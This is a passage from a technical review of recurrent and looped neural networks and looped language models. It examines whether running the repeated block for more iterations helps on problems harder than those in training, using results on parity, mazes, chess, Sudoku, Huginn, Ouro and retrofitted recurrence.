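The swap test helps show whether a network is counting its iterations, which accuracy on the training problems could not. A network following the stop-at-32 rule would recover if its state were replaced with zeros, because this would also reset its counter. But it would fail the swap test, because the state from maze B would come with a counter that had already reached 32, so the network would leave B's path in place. The networks that solved maze A after the swap were evidently still using the problem to revise their answers at iteration 50, well past their training depth of 30.

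A test on 48-bit strings supports this. After 50 iterations, when the answer was already complete, the researchers flipped one bit of the input. The networks with recall corrected their answers, and they took longer when the flipped bit was nearer the start of the string, which is the pattern the carry rule would produce.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the state changed from one iteration to the next. The changes shrank in networks with recall and grew enormously in those without it. The researchers took the shrinking as a sign that the state was settling at a fixed point.

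However, a network that recovers may still be using a faulty procedure. Knutson and colleagues tested the maze network on 9×9 mazes where the starting square could have more than one way out, which never happened in the training data. The network solved only 72% of them, although they were no larger than the mazes it had trained on.

### Looped transformers and the number of steps

Any position in a transformer can draw directly on distant ones, unlike in a convolutional network, but ordinary transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Fan and colleagues tested whether looping would help.

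The step that their tasks repeat must be a program in RASP-L, a small programming language without loops for operations that a fixed-depth transformer can learn to perform on inputs of any length. RASP-L can express counting and sorting, but nobody knows a RASP-L program that produces the answer one token at a time for parity, for addition, or for copying a string with repeated symbols. A single loop around a RASP-L program is enough for all three. Their parity program, for example, shifts the whole string one place to the right at each iteration and combines the bit that arrives at the answer position with the result so far. Their definition excludes tasks that need two different loops, one after the other.

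In training, a supervisor has to supply the number of iterations for each problem as well as the answer, though this is much less than a label for every intermediate step. Bansal and colleagues did not need this number because they used the same maximum of 30 iterations for every problem.

After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, the looped transformer computed parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40. It was also almost perfect at addition and copying on problems ten places longer than any in training, where an ordinary transformer of comparable depth failed. A transformer that always looped 20 times did better than the ordinary one on several tasks, but worse than the one that adjusted the number of loops to the problem. These increases in length are much smaller than the one from 32 to 512 bits, though the researchers say that limited computing resources kept them from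 training on longer problems.

For the main results, Fan and colleagues gave the model the correct number of iterations in testing too. Their alternative is a version of the confidence rule:

$$T = \arg\min_{t \le T_{\max}} \text{loss}(p_t, \hat{y}_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the set of probabilities the model outputs after $t$ iterations, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the most probable answer under $p_t$. The loss is lowest when the model gives its own answer a probability close to 1.

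When the rule was applied to all test problems of one length together, it chose iterations where accuracy was nearly perfect. Applying it to each problem separately worked almost as well for addition, copying and multiplication, where the model kept its answer for a while after finding it. It worked less well for parity, where the answer kept changing, so stopping slightly early or late could give a wrong one. A supervisor could still pool many unlabeled strings of the same length. It is harder to see how to pool research problems, because nobody knows which of them need the same number of steps.

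### Why chess gained least

Strings and mazes are unusually favorable tests. A short program can label a string or maze of any size without error, so the researchers had as many easy labels as they wanted and could check the hard answers. Both tasks have known algorithms that repeat a simple local rule. Dead-end filling, for instance, solves a maze without loops by repeatedly blocking any open square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and finish, until only the path remains. Knutson and colleagues found that the output of the maze network from Bansal and colleagues matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes.

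A convolutional network is well suited to a rule like this, because each layer looks only at neighboring squares and treats every part of the maze the same way. A 201×201 maze contains the same kinds of corners and dead ends as a 9×9 one, only more of them. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) argues that researchers should separate problems that need more steps at a fixed size from problems that are simply larger. Longer strings and bigger mazes are larger and also need more steps, so the results reflect both the extra iterations and an ability to handle larger inputs that the designers partly built in.

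A chessboard always has 64 squares, so this complication doesn't arise in chess. But chess puzzles' difficulty ratings measure how often people fail. People can find a puzzle hard because the best move looks absurd, even if seeing why it works takes only a few steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be a weak measure of how much computation a puzzle needs. If so, we have no reason to expect extra iterations to help much on higher-rated puzzles.

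The chess networks had also not fully mastered the easy puzzles. The best design from Bansal and colleagues scored above 99% on its training puzzles but only 94% on new puzzles of the same difficulty, whereas the corresponding string networks scored 100% on new strings. Some of what the chess network learned must therefore have been specific to the training puzzles, and running it for longer would not turn that into a general method. This is unsurprising because chess has no known rule as short as the carry rule. Strong chess programs search through possible moves and replies and evaluate positions, while a puzzle's label gives only the best first move.

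Recurrence was still useful in chess. The best recurrent design solved 83% of the harder puzzles, compared with 61% for the feed-forward network. But little of this advantage seems to come from running beyond the training depth. With recall alone, accuracy peaked at 29 iterations, one fewer than in training. Adding the progressive loss moved the peak to 57 iterations but raised peak accuracy by less than a percentage point. Together, recall and the progressive loss improved on the 2021 design by only about four points. These changes still helped on much harder puzzles, but Bansal and colleagues report an apparent ceiling on accuracy, which they do not explain.

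## Why do extra iterations sometimes stop helping or make answers worse?

Networks with recall kept their maze solutions for thousands of iterations, the 2021 networks lost theirs, and the chess networks gained little from running longer. To see where such differences come from, it helps to treat the trained block as a function that the network applies over and over:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $z_t$ is the state after $t$ iterations. After training, $f$ is fixed, and each state depends only on the problem and the previous state. Repeating $f$ can move the state closer to an answer, keep changing it without settling, or move it away from an answer it had already reached.

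### Settling, marginal and drifting states

Suppose the state is a single number, the right answer is 10, and the output head rounds the state to the nearest whole number. At each iteration, the block multiplies the state's distance from 10 by a fixed factor $a$:

$$z_{t+1} = 10 + a\,(z_t - 10)$$

| Factor $a$ | Start | After 4 iterations | After 8 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 10.01 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
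| 0.5 | 13 | 10.19 | 10.01 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 10.1 | 10.21 | 10.43 | 10.89 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 16.22 | 22.90 | 36.75 |

With a factor of 0.5, the state settles at 10. If harder problems start further from the answer, they need more iterations. A state that starts at 13 gives the right answer after three iterations, and one that starts at 110 gives it after eight.

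With a factor of 1, an error stays the same size, so extra iterations don't help. With a factor of 1.2, the error grows with each iteration and eventually causes overthinking. For example, a state that starts at 10.1 gives the right answer for eight iterations and a wrong one from the ninth onward.

A real network's state contains many numbers, so a disturbance can shrink in some directions while growing in others. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* therefore estimates the average growth rate of a small disturbance in the direction where it grows fastest. In the one-number example, this rate is the natural logarithm of $a$, which is −0.69, 0 and 0.18 for the three factors. The researchers call a network settling if the rate is below −0.05, drifting if it is above 0.05, and marginal in between. A marginal state in a real network can also keep moving indefinitely without approaching anything.

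### When the starting state stops mattering

The settling rule in the example reaches 10 from any starting number. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls this property path independence. A network has it if, for a given problem, the state ends up behaving the same way wherever it starts. The paper contrasts the rule $z_{t+1} = (z_t + 1)/2$, which always approaches 1, with $z_{t+1} = z_t + 1$, whose result depends on the starting number and the number of iterations. The paper's hypothesis is that path-independent networks make better use of extra iterations.

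A path-independent network can be accurate only with recall, which means that it keeps receiving the problem as it iterates. Its starting state eventually makes no difference to its answer, so if it received the problem only through that state, it would end up giving every maze the same answer.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two problems until it reaches its long-run behavior. They then run it again on each problem, starting from the other problem's final state. The score is the cosine similarity between the old and new final states for each problem, and 1 means they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, one network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the second network, they reduced its accuracy to zero, but the same search did not lower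 the first network's accuracy.

This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers retrained twelve parity networks under different conditions. Starting half the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalizing agreement between runs from different starts reduced both path independence and accuracy. Random starts might also help for other reasons, but the penalty's opposite effect makes a coincidence less likely. On individual strings, agreement between runs also usually went with a correct answer, and checking for agreement requires no labels.

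A network can be path-independent without reaching a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues ran the maze network from Bansal and colleagues for 3,400 iterations, and on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59, its state ended up alternating between two points. The network still solved these mazes because both points decode to the correct path. Bansal and colleagues had taken the shrinking changes in the network's state as a sign that it was settling at a fixed point. The maze network from Anil and colleagues did reach a fixed point every time, but it made mistakes on the largest mazes. A common stopping rule ends the run once the state has almost stopped changing, so it would never stop a network that keeps alternating like this.

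### Guaranteeing that the state settles

Training can encourage path independence, but a designer can also build it in. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, do this by limiting how far the block can spread two states apart:

$$\|f(v, x) - f(w, x)\| \le K\,\|v - w\|, \qquad K < 1$$

The bars measure distance, and the smallest $K$ that works for all pairs of states is the block's Lipschitz constant. In the one-number example, this constant is $a$. If two runs on the same problem start a distance $d$ apart, then after $t$ iterations they are at most $K^t d$ apart. This bound shrinks to zero, so every run ends at the same fixed point.

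Bear and colleagues found that layers in the earlier recall networks could usually stretch the state, which sometimes made its numbers grow until they overflowed. To prevent this, they divide each layer's weights by slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. They also combine old and new values by taking a weighted average instead of adding them. The network can still take in the original problem at every iteration without restriction, because the problem adds the same amount to both runs and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

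The constraint made training much more dependable. The researchers trained 30 narrow networks with the constraint and some smaller changes, and 30 ordinary recall networks, on 32-bit parity. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with two of the ordinary ones. Constrained networks also extrapolated from 17×17 to 33×33 mazes. But when trained on 9×9 mazes, as in earlier work, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. On chess, accuracy reached about the same ceiling as before. Bear and colleagues note that the chess networks also fell short of 100% in training.

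Settling too quickly is also harmful, because the first bit of a long string may need 100 iterations to affect the last answer. If each iteration multiplies the effect by 0.99, about 37% remains after 100 iterations, but at 0.5 practically nothing does. Bear and colleagues therefore aim for a constant $K$ just below 1. Any fixed $K$ below 1 still limits how long the string can be, because on a long enough string too little of the first bit's effect would survive to change the last answer.

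The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is good. Bear and colleagues trained a constrained network to find short round trips through 15 cities and tested it on 30. Its trips had an average length of 6.02, which was shorter than the 15.0 for random trips but longer than the 3.50 from always going to the nearest unvisited city.

### When an answer can no longer change

A supervisor who has run a network for 50 iterations might want to know whether the answer could still change at iteration 500. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* proves a condition under which it cannot. Let $\delta_t = \|z_{t+1} - z_t\|$ be the distance the state moves in one iteration. The remaining path is the total distance it will still travel:

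$$R_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The decision margin $\mu(z_t)$ is the distance from the current state to the nearest state that would give a different answer. If the state travels a total distance of $R_t$, it can never be more than $R_t$ away from where it is now, even if it moves in a straight line. Formally, for any later iteration $s$,

$$\|z_s - z_t\| \le \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \cdots + \delta_{s-1} \le R_t$$

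So if $R_t < \mu(z_t)$, the state can't reach a different answer, and the present answer is final.

In the example with a factor of 0.5 and a start at 13, the state after four iterations is 10.1875. It has 0.1875 left to travel, which is less than the 0.3125 between it and the nearest change of answer at 10.5, so the answer 10 is final. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. After three iterations the state was at 10.375, with 0.375 left to travel and only 0.125 to the boundary, so it didn't meet the condition even though its answer of 10 was already final.

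An answer that has stayed the same for many iterations may still change if the total distance the state has left to travel is infinite. Suppose the state falls by 0.01 at each iteration, and the output is "yes" while the state is positive. If the state starts at 5, the output is "yes" for almost 500 iterations and then "no". Steps that shrink toward zero don't always prevent this, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually cover any distance.

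A supervisor can't observe future steps and has to estimate them. If each step is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, with $\gamma < 1$, the remaining path is at most $\delta_t / (1 - \gamma)$. This bound can fail if the steps stop shrinking at that rate.

The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so if training had produced a block that settles at 11 instead of 10, the same calculation would show that it settles at 11.

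### Testing whether settling helps

Labovich has analyzed the stability of fixed points in looped transformers theoretically. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* measures settling in trained networks and then checks how they do on harder problems. Its main tasks keep the input at one size and increase the number of steps a standard solution method needs:

- Sudoku puzzles become harder as more squares are blank.
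- In reachability, the network must say which of 16 points in a graph connect to a starting point, and harder graphs have longer paths.
- In addition of two 32-bit numbers, harder problems have longer runs of carries.

The researchers trained networks with 16 iterations on 800 examples from each easy level and tested them with up to 128 iterations. They compared their own design with seven existing designs, rebuilt at a similar size and trained on the same data. Their design uses recall and, in Sudoku, a block that passes information along rows, columns and boxes. It also has a fixed-point objective, which penalizes the size of the last update during training and so trains the block to leave its final state almost unchanged.

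On the first Sudoku level beyond training, this design solved 19% of puzzles with 16 iterations and 34% with more. This is extrapolation by iteration, but it is hard to interpret because the 34% counts any legal way of filling the grid, and only about 6% of puzzles at this level have a single solution. 6.2% of the answers matched the grid the researchers had used to make the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that completing a grid with many legal solutions is partly a different skill from deducing the only one.

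On reachability, the same design solved 92% of the problems at the first harder level with both 16 and 128 iterations. The longest path in any test had 12 steps, so 16 iterations were always enough. The extra iterations didn't lower accuracy, but this test couldn't have shown a benefit from them.

In a stricter test using addition, the researchers retrained their networks with eight iterations and gave them problems with carry runs of 16 and 28. Of 25 networks, only one solved more than half the problems with runs of 16, and none did so with runs of 28. An earlier batch of five had included one success, which is a good reason to distrust results from so few networks. The settling design mostly failed this test, which comes closest to what a supervisor needs because the problems required more steps than the networks had ever run in training.

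Larger inputs were a separate problem. Networks that did well on graphs of the sizes they had trained on failed completely on larger graphs.

Networks that settled kept nearly all their accuracy when run longer. Of the 164 networks that had learned their training problems, 17 settled, and none of those lost more than 0.4 percentage points. About 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than ten points. One marginal network, a version of the Universal Transformer (an early looped transformer), solved 95% of the harder addition problems at 32 iterations but only 5% at 128.

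The researchers also removed the fixed-point objective from their own design and added it to a generic recurrent network. The next table shows the best accuracy on the first harder level and the largest drop in accuracy at any level by iteration 128, in percentage points.

| Task and network | Best accuracy without the objective | Best accuracy with it | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
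| Sudoku, their design | 3% | 34% | 4 | 0 |
| Reachability, their design | 97% | 92% | 37 | 0 |
| Addition, generic network | 12% | 88% | 91 | 0 |

Without the training penalty, the Sudoku network drifted instead of settling. On reachability, the network trained without it peaked slightly higher but then lost many of its correct answers as it kept iterating. The rest of the design stayed the same, which is good evidence that the penalty causes the difference. Penalizing only changes in the answer, which left the state free to move, gave 0% on the harder Sudoku puzzles, so the state itself apparently has to settle.

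The effect depends on the design and on the strength of the penalty. Adding the objective to the Universal Transformer reduced its losses on addition but lowered its best accuracy from 72% to 54%. With a penalty twenty times stronger, the Sudoku network reached perfect training accuracy but solved no harder puzzles. A very small Lipschitz constant would have a similar effect, because it would stop information from travelling far enough. Without the part of the block that follows rows, columns and boxes, the Sudoku network settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles, even easy ones.

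### Mazes that are harder without being larger

Dead-end filling is an orderly procedure that can still settle on a wrong answer. It works on mazes without loops, the only kind the maze networks were trained on. Knutson and colleagues opened some walls at random to create loops. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbors, so dead-end filling never blocks it. Once the dead ends are filled, further iterations change nothing, and the loops remain in the answer.

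The network from Bansal and colleagues made the same mistake. Its accuracy fell quickly as the number of loops in the mazes increased, and running it beyond 30 iterations didn't change its output. Its output settled as it should, but its procedure was wrong for these mazes.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest procedure that fits their training data. If so, more varied easy problems should help. When the researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with even a very small share of the walls opened, overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes. The researchers could also no longer match the networks' answers to a known algorithm. A supervisor who adds new kinds of easy problems to fix one failure could therefore lose some of the extrapolation that made recurrence attractive.

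Mazes whose starting square had several exits caused a different failure. Dead-end filling solves these mazes, but the network from Bansal and colleagues often didn't, and the one from Anil and colleagues solved only 94% of the 9×9 ones. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, and extra iterations didn't eliminate it. The networks had therefore learned only an approximation of dead-end filling.

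### Do small puzzle models reason by iterating?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two small recurrent models from 2025, solve difficult puzzles after training on relatively few examples. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. HRM solves 55% of them, but its training puzzles are as hard as the test puzzles, so the score is not evidence of easy-to-hard generalization. The experiments are still useful because they track HRM's state from one iteration to the next.

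When HRM solved a hard puzzle, further iterations left the solution unchanged, but on very easy puzzles they often didn't. This contradicted its designers' assumption that a correct solution would be a fixed point. When Ren and Liu blanked out one row or one square of a finished grid, HRM kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. On some grids with a single blank square, it never produced the correct solution. HRM had been trained only on hard puzzles, and adding partly solved copies of them to the training data removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

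HRM's error fell smoothly with each iteration when averaged over many hard puzzles. On individual puzzles, it usually stayed level for many iterations and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never dropped. In some failures, the state settled at a wrong fixed point. Ren and Liu examined one such point and found a grid with few repeated digits, where moving toward the correct solution would first have created more repeats.

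Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing and not reasoning. A sound method would give the same result if every 3 became a 7 and every 7 a 3, but HRM's results often changed. They gave it more guesses by renaming the digits in nine ways and using ten copies of the model saved during training, then took a majority vote among the runs that finished. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%. "Guessing" may still be a little strong, since a person can also stare at a Sudoku for ten minutes and then finish it in one minute after finding the crucial digit.

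How these models are trained may explain some of this. Training through many iterations takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, so developers usually adjust the block based on its effect in only the last iteration or the last few. These adjustments don't account for how an early iteration's state helps later ones. In *Thinking with Looped Flows*, Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead show the model noisy versions of the solution during training and reduce the noise at each iteration, so each iteration has its own task on the way to the answer. With the same architecture as TRM, their method raised accuracy from 44.6% to 58.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and from 7.8% to 12.2% on its harder successor. They also report that it avoided the unstable behavior found in earlier models.

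Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, are more optimistic about iteration. They propose that recurrent models generalize when they learn attractors (stable fixed points that nearby states approach) that correspond to valid solutions. Their model reached over 99% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 2.6% for a feed-forward model, using the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers. It also combines runs from several random starting states. If the model were fully path independent, those runs would all end in the same place and combining them would not help. Since it does help, some wrong attractors probably remain.

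The design did much worse when *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* rebuilt it and trained it only on the paper's easier Sudoku levels. It learned those levels perfectly but solved about 1% of the next level, and extra iterations didn't help. Removing the design's own fixed-point penalty, which training had failed to reduce, raised this to 34%. The rebuilt models were small and trained on little data, so these results are weak evidence about the original model's limits. But they show that a design can do very well on hard puzzles and still fail to extrapolate from easy ones.

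### A language model that doesn't settle

The same researchers applied their measurements to Huginn, the looped language model from Geiping and colleagues. They followed the state at 2,585 tokens, and it didn't settle at any of them. On one set of arithmetic problems, the chosen token typically stopped changing after 10 to 12 iterations, but the state kept moving just as fast, so the proof about final answers doesn't apply. The iteration at which the token stopped changing also wasn't clearly related to the problem's difficulty.

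Huginn's accuracy on simple addition problems with carries was 69% at eight iterations and zero from 32 onward, where it gave the same wrong token for every input. Stopping as soon as the answer stops changing between iterations doesn't fully solve this, since that rule gave 56% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best fixed number of iterations. Finding that best number required labeled examples.

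The researchers then trained a small add-on to the repeated block without labels. It pulled the states from 16 to 128 iterations toward the original model's state after eight. At 128 iterations, this raised accuracy on copying a digit from 0% to 100% and on repeating a letter from 0% to 51%, although the add-on's training had included neither task. But no repaired version, at any number of iterations, beat the original model's best result. The repair made extra iterations safe, but they still didn't help solve harder problems. On a task that requires following a chain of ten links, accuracy stayed at chance even when the researchers trained the model directly on it.

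## Does the result carry over to language models?

The maze networks improved in three ways when they ran for longer, and accounts of looped language models often run the three together:

1. More iterations help up to the training depth.
2. More iterations help beyond the training depth.
3. More iterations help on problems harder than any in training.

Only the third claim supports the supervision proposal, because the supervisor's hard problems are the ones that people can't label for training. The first claim is much weaker. Removing the last ten layers of an ordinary transformer also makes it worse, and nobody takes this as evidence that the transformer extrapolates. The second claim is about running the block for more iterations than in training, and a model could satisfy it on problems no harder than its training problems. A weaker version of the second claim is only that extra iterations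 do no harm. Most studies of looped language models test the first or second claim.

### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues call the three parts of Huginn, their looped model, the prelude $P$ (the encoder), the core block $R$ (the part that repeats) and the coda $C$ (the output layers). For a text $x$ and $r$ iterations, the model computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

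The random starting state $s_0$ and recall, the repeated use of $e$, both come from the research on path independence in small networks.

The number of iterations in training was random, with an average of 32. It was usually lower than that, but under the formula used, about one draw in twenty is above 64. To save memory, the researchers updated the core block based only on its effect in the last eight iterations.

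They trained the model on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing, then varied the number of iterations it ran on standard multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
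| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on SciQ is near its ceiling after eight iterations, while accuracy on MMLU is still at chance and improves only later. No benchmark in the table gains much between 16 and 32 iterations. Geiping and colleagues describe the curves as S-shaped, with harder tasks levelling off later.

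Huginn also improved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from zero with one iteration to about 42% with 32. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of iterating, because the model hardly ever ran for a single iteration in training. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that has the same number of parameters and the same training data. After 180 billion tokens of training, the ordinary model scored about 2% and the recurrent one about 10%. But the recurrent model used far more computation per token, and the researchers leave a comparison at equal computation to future work.

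All of this supports the first claim. Huginn's best GSM8K score, 47%, came from a test with 64 iterations, but it had often run that many iterations in training. The test also used weights averaged over many saved copies of the model.

Two observations of Huginn are less encouraging for the proposal. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping at each token once another iteration hardly changed the predicted probabilities. Under this rule, the model used about 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Moral questions are unlikely to need more consecutive steps than math problems, so the number of iterations probably reflects something else, such as how many continuations are plausible. They also found states that drift steadily in one direction, which they say the model could use to count its iterations. A model would need such a count to follow the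 stop-at-32 rule.

The smooth benchmark curves also hide the problems described in the previous section, where Huginn's state didn't settle and its accuracy on simple addition fell to zero.

### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. Each iteration runs the whole stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, and neither model uses recall.

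Ouro's training asks for a prediction after every iteration. A small added component, the exit gate, gives a probability $p(t)$ of stopping after iteration $t$. If $\ell^{(t)}$ is the loss of the prediction at that point, the training loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is high when the gate spreads its probability evenly over the possible stopping points, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training rewards high entropy. Without this reward, the gate tends to put all its probability on the last iteration. With $T = 4$, the loss trains four predictions and does not constrain what a fifth iteration does.

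Zhu and colleagues began training with eight iterations and reduced the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because training had become unstable. They nevertheless describe four as the largest number of iterations in training, and call tests with five to eight iterations extrapolation. These tests ran the models at depths that had not been used for the last 4.7 trillion tokens of training.

The next table gives accuracy in percent. The "Thinking" versions had further training on 8.3 million worked examples and write out long chains of thought. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level science and math problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

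| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
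| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Accuracy peaks between three and five iterations in every row. The later losses are small on MMLU, but the larger Thinking model loses about half its accuracy on both competition tests by the eighth iteration. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer depends on a single prediction, while a worked solution depends on thousands of consecutive tokens, so a slight deterioration at each token adds up. Ouro therefore supports the first claim but counts against the second.

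The gains up to four iterations are still large, and Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments to see where they come from. Looping didn't help small models store more facts, since they stored about two bits per parameter with or without it, but it did help them combine what they had stored. In one task, a model had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, with a maximum length of 24, a two-layer block run six times scored 78%. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation with about six times as many parameters in its layers, scored 35%. Training included expressions of every length up to 24, so this experiment doesn't test the third claim either.

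Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Responses became safer as iterations increased, even from five to eight iterations, where accuracy on other tests fell. They also found that more iterations separated harmful requests more clearly from harmless ones in the smaller model's internal states.

This is the study's best evidence for the second claim, but the harmfulness score may have fallen for another reason. A model that is getting worse at solving problems may also be getting worse at writing usable instructions for something dangerous, which would lower the score too. The clearer separation of internal states counts somewhat against this explanation. Either way, recognizing that a request is harmful does not obviously require more steps, so the result has little bearing on hard reasoning.

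### Adding recurrence to an existing model

Training a looped model from nothing is expensive. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, convert ordinary models instead. For TinyLlama, a model with 22 layers, they did this as follows:

1. Keep the first four layers as the prelude.
2. Discard the next six.
3. Make the following eight the repeated block, with recall.
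4. Keep the last four as the coda.
5. Train the result on about 50 billion tokens of math text, gradually raising the average number of iterations to a target.

This works because each transformer layer adds its results to a shared running state, so a later layer's output has roughly the right form to serve as an earlier layer's input. The researchers tried four targets and tested each model on GSM8K with up to 32 iterations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

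| Average iterations in training | 1 in testing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 34.3 | 40.5 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 11.4 | 32.4 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| 32 | 5.6 | 24.2 | 39.7 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 45.0 |

The original TinyLlama scored 26.6% after training on the same text, so the converted models did considerably better with fewer parameters. Some of this advantage comes from extra computation in training, but the recurrent models also did better at equal training computation.

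The first row is the most informative for the second claim. Training used an average of four iterations, and a draw as high as 32 would be extremely rare, so the test at 32 runs the block for far more iterations than it normally did in training. Accuracy stays flat. This matches the weak version of the second claim and improves on Ouro, but the additional 28 iterations would not help a supervisor.

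The number of iterations in training mattered more. With eight iterations at test time, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.3% as the average number of training iterations increased from 4 to 32. But even the model trained with an average of 32 gained nothing after its eighth iteration, so the problems in GSM8K may not need more.

McLeish and colleagues list as an open problem how best to build models that can solve problems harder than those in training by iterating more at test time. They don't claim to have shown such extrapolation. Three of them also worked on the maze networks that trained on 9×9 mazes and solved 201×201 ones, so they are well placed to judge how the two results differ.

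### Trying to stop the decline

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to fix Ouro's losses in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*. They first studied a one-layer block that learned to add four-digit numbers with four iterations. They found that its behavior over many iterations depended mainly on where it normalizes, or rescales, its internal values. If the block rescales only the input to each update, the state grows with every iteration until the answers are wrong. If it rescales the whole state after each update, the state stays bounded but settles at values that give poor answers.

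Their remedy, called STARS, penalizes the growth of small disturbances. Near a given state, the block's effect on a small disturbance $v$ is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) records how each number in the new state responds to each number in the old one. Repeated multiplication by $J$ makes a disturbance die out if the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $J$ is below 1. This value, the spectral radius, plays the role of the factor $a$ in the one-number example from the previous section. Computing it exactly would be far too slow for a language model, so the researchers estimate the direction that grows fastest, scale $v$ to length 1 in that direction, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

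$$\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,\|Jv\|^2$$

They apply the penalty after a random number of iterations so that it covers many of the states the model passes through. Unlike the Lipschitz constraint that Bear and colleagues built into their networks, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will settle, only makes it more likely.

On four-digit addition, the repaired block scored 100% no matter how many iterations it ran. This is a good result for stability, but the test problems were the same size as the training problems, and extra iterations could not raise the score.

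STARS only partly fixed the problem on Ouro. The researchers trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model further on 400,000 math problems, with and without STARS. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five sets of math problems.

| Version | 2 iterations | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Further training, no STARS | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Further training with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

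STARS raised the peak and halved the decline that followed. But the model still lost almost nine points between four and eight iterations, although it was trained with a random number of iterations from 1 to 16, typically five or six. So even the first claim fails for the upper part of the model's training range.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on the difference between consecutive states, but it hardly helped. This is surprising, because a penalty on the size of the last update made a very large difference in the small Sudoku and addition networks described in the previous section. The designs differ in several ways; for example, Yang and colleagues' one-layer block lacks recall. Nobody seems to have established which difference matters, so a developer can't assume that a fix that works in one kind of recurrent network will work in another.

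### Hard problems in the training text

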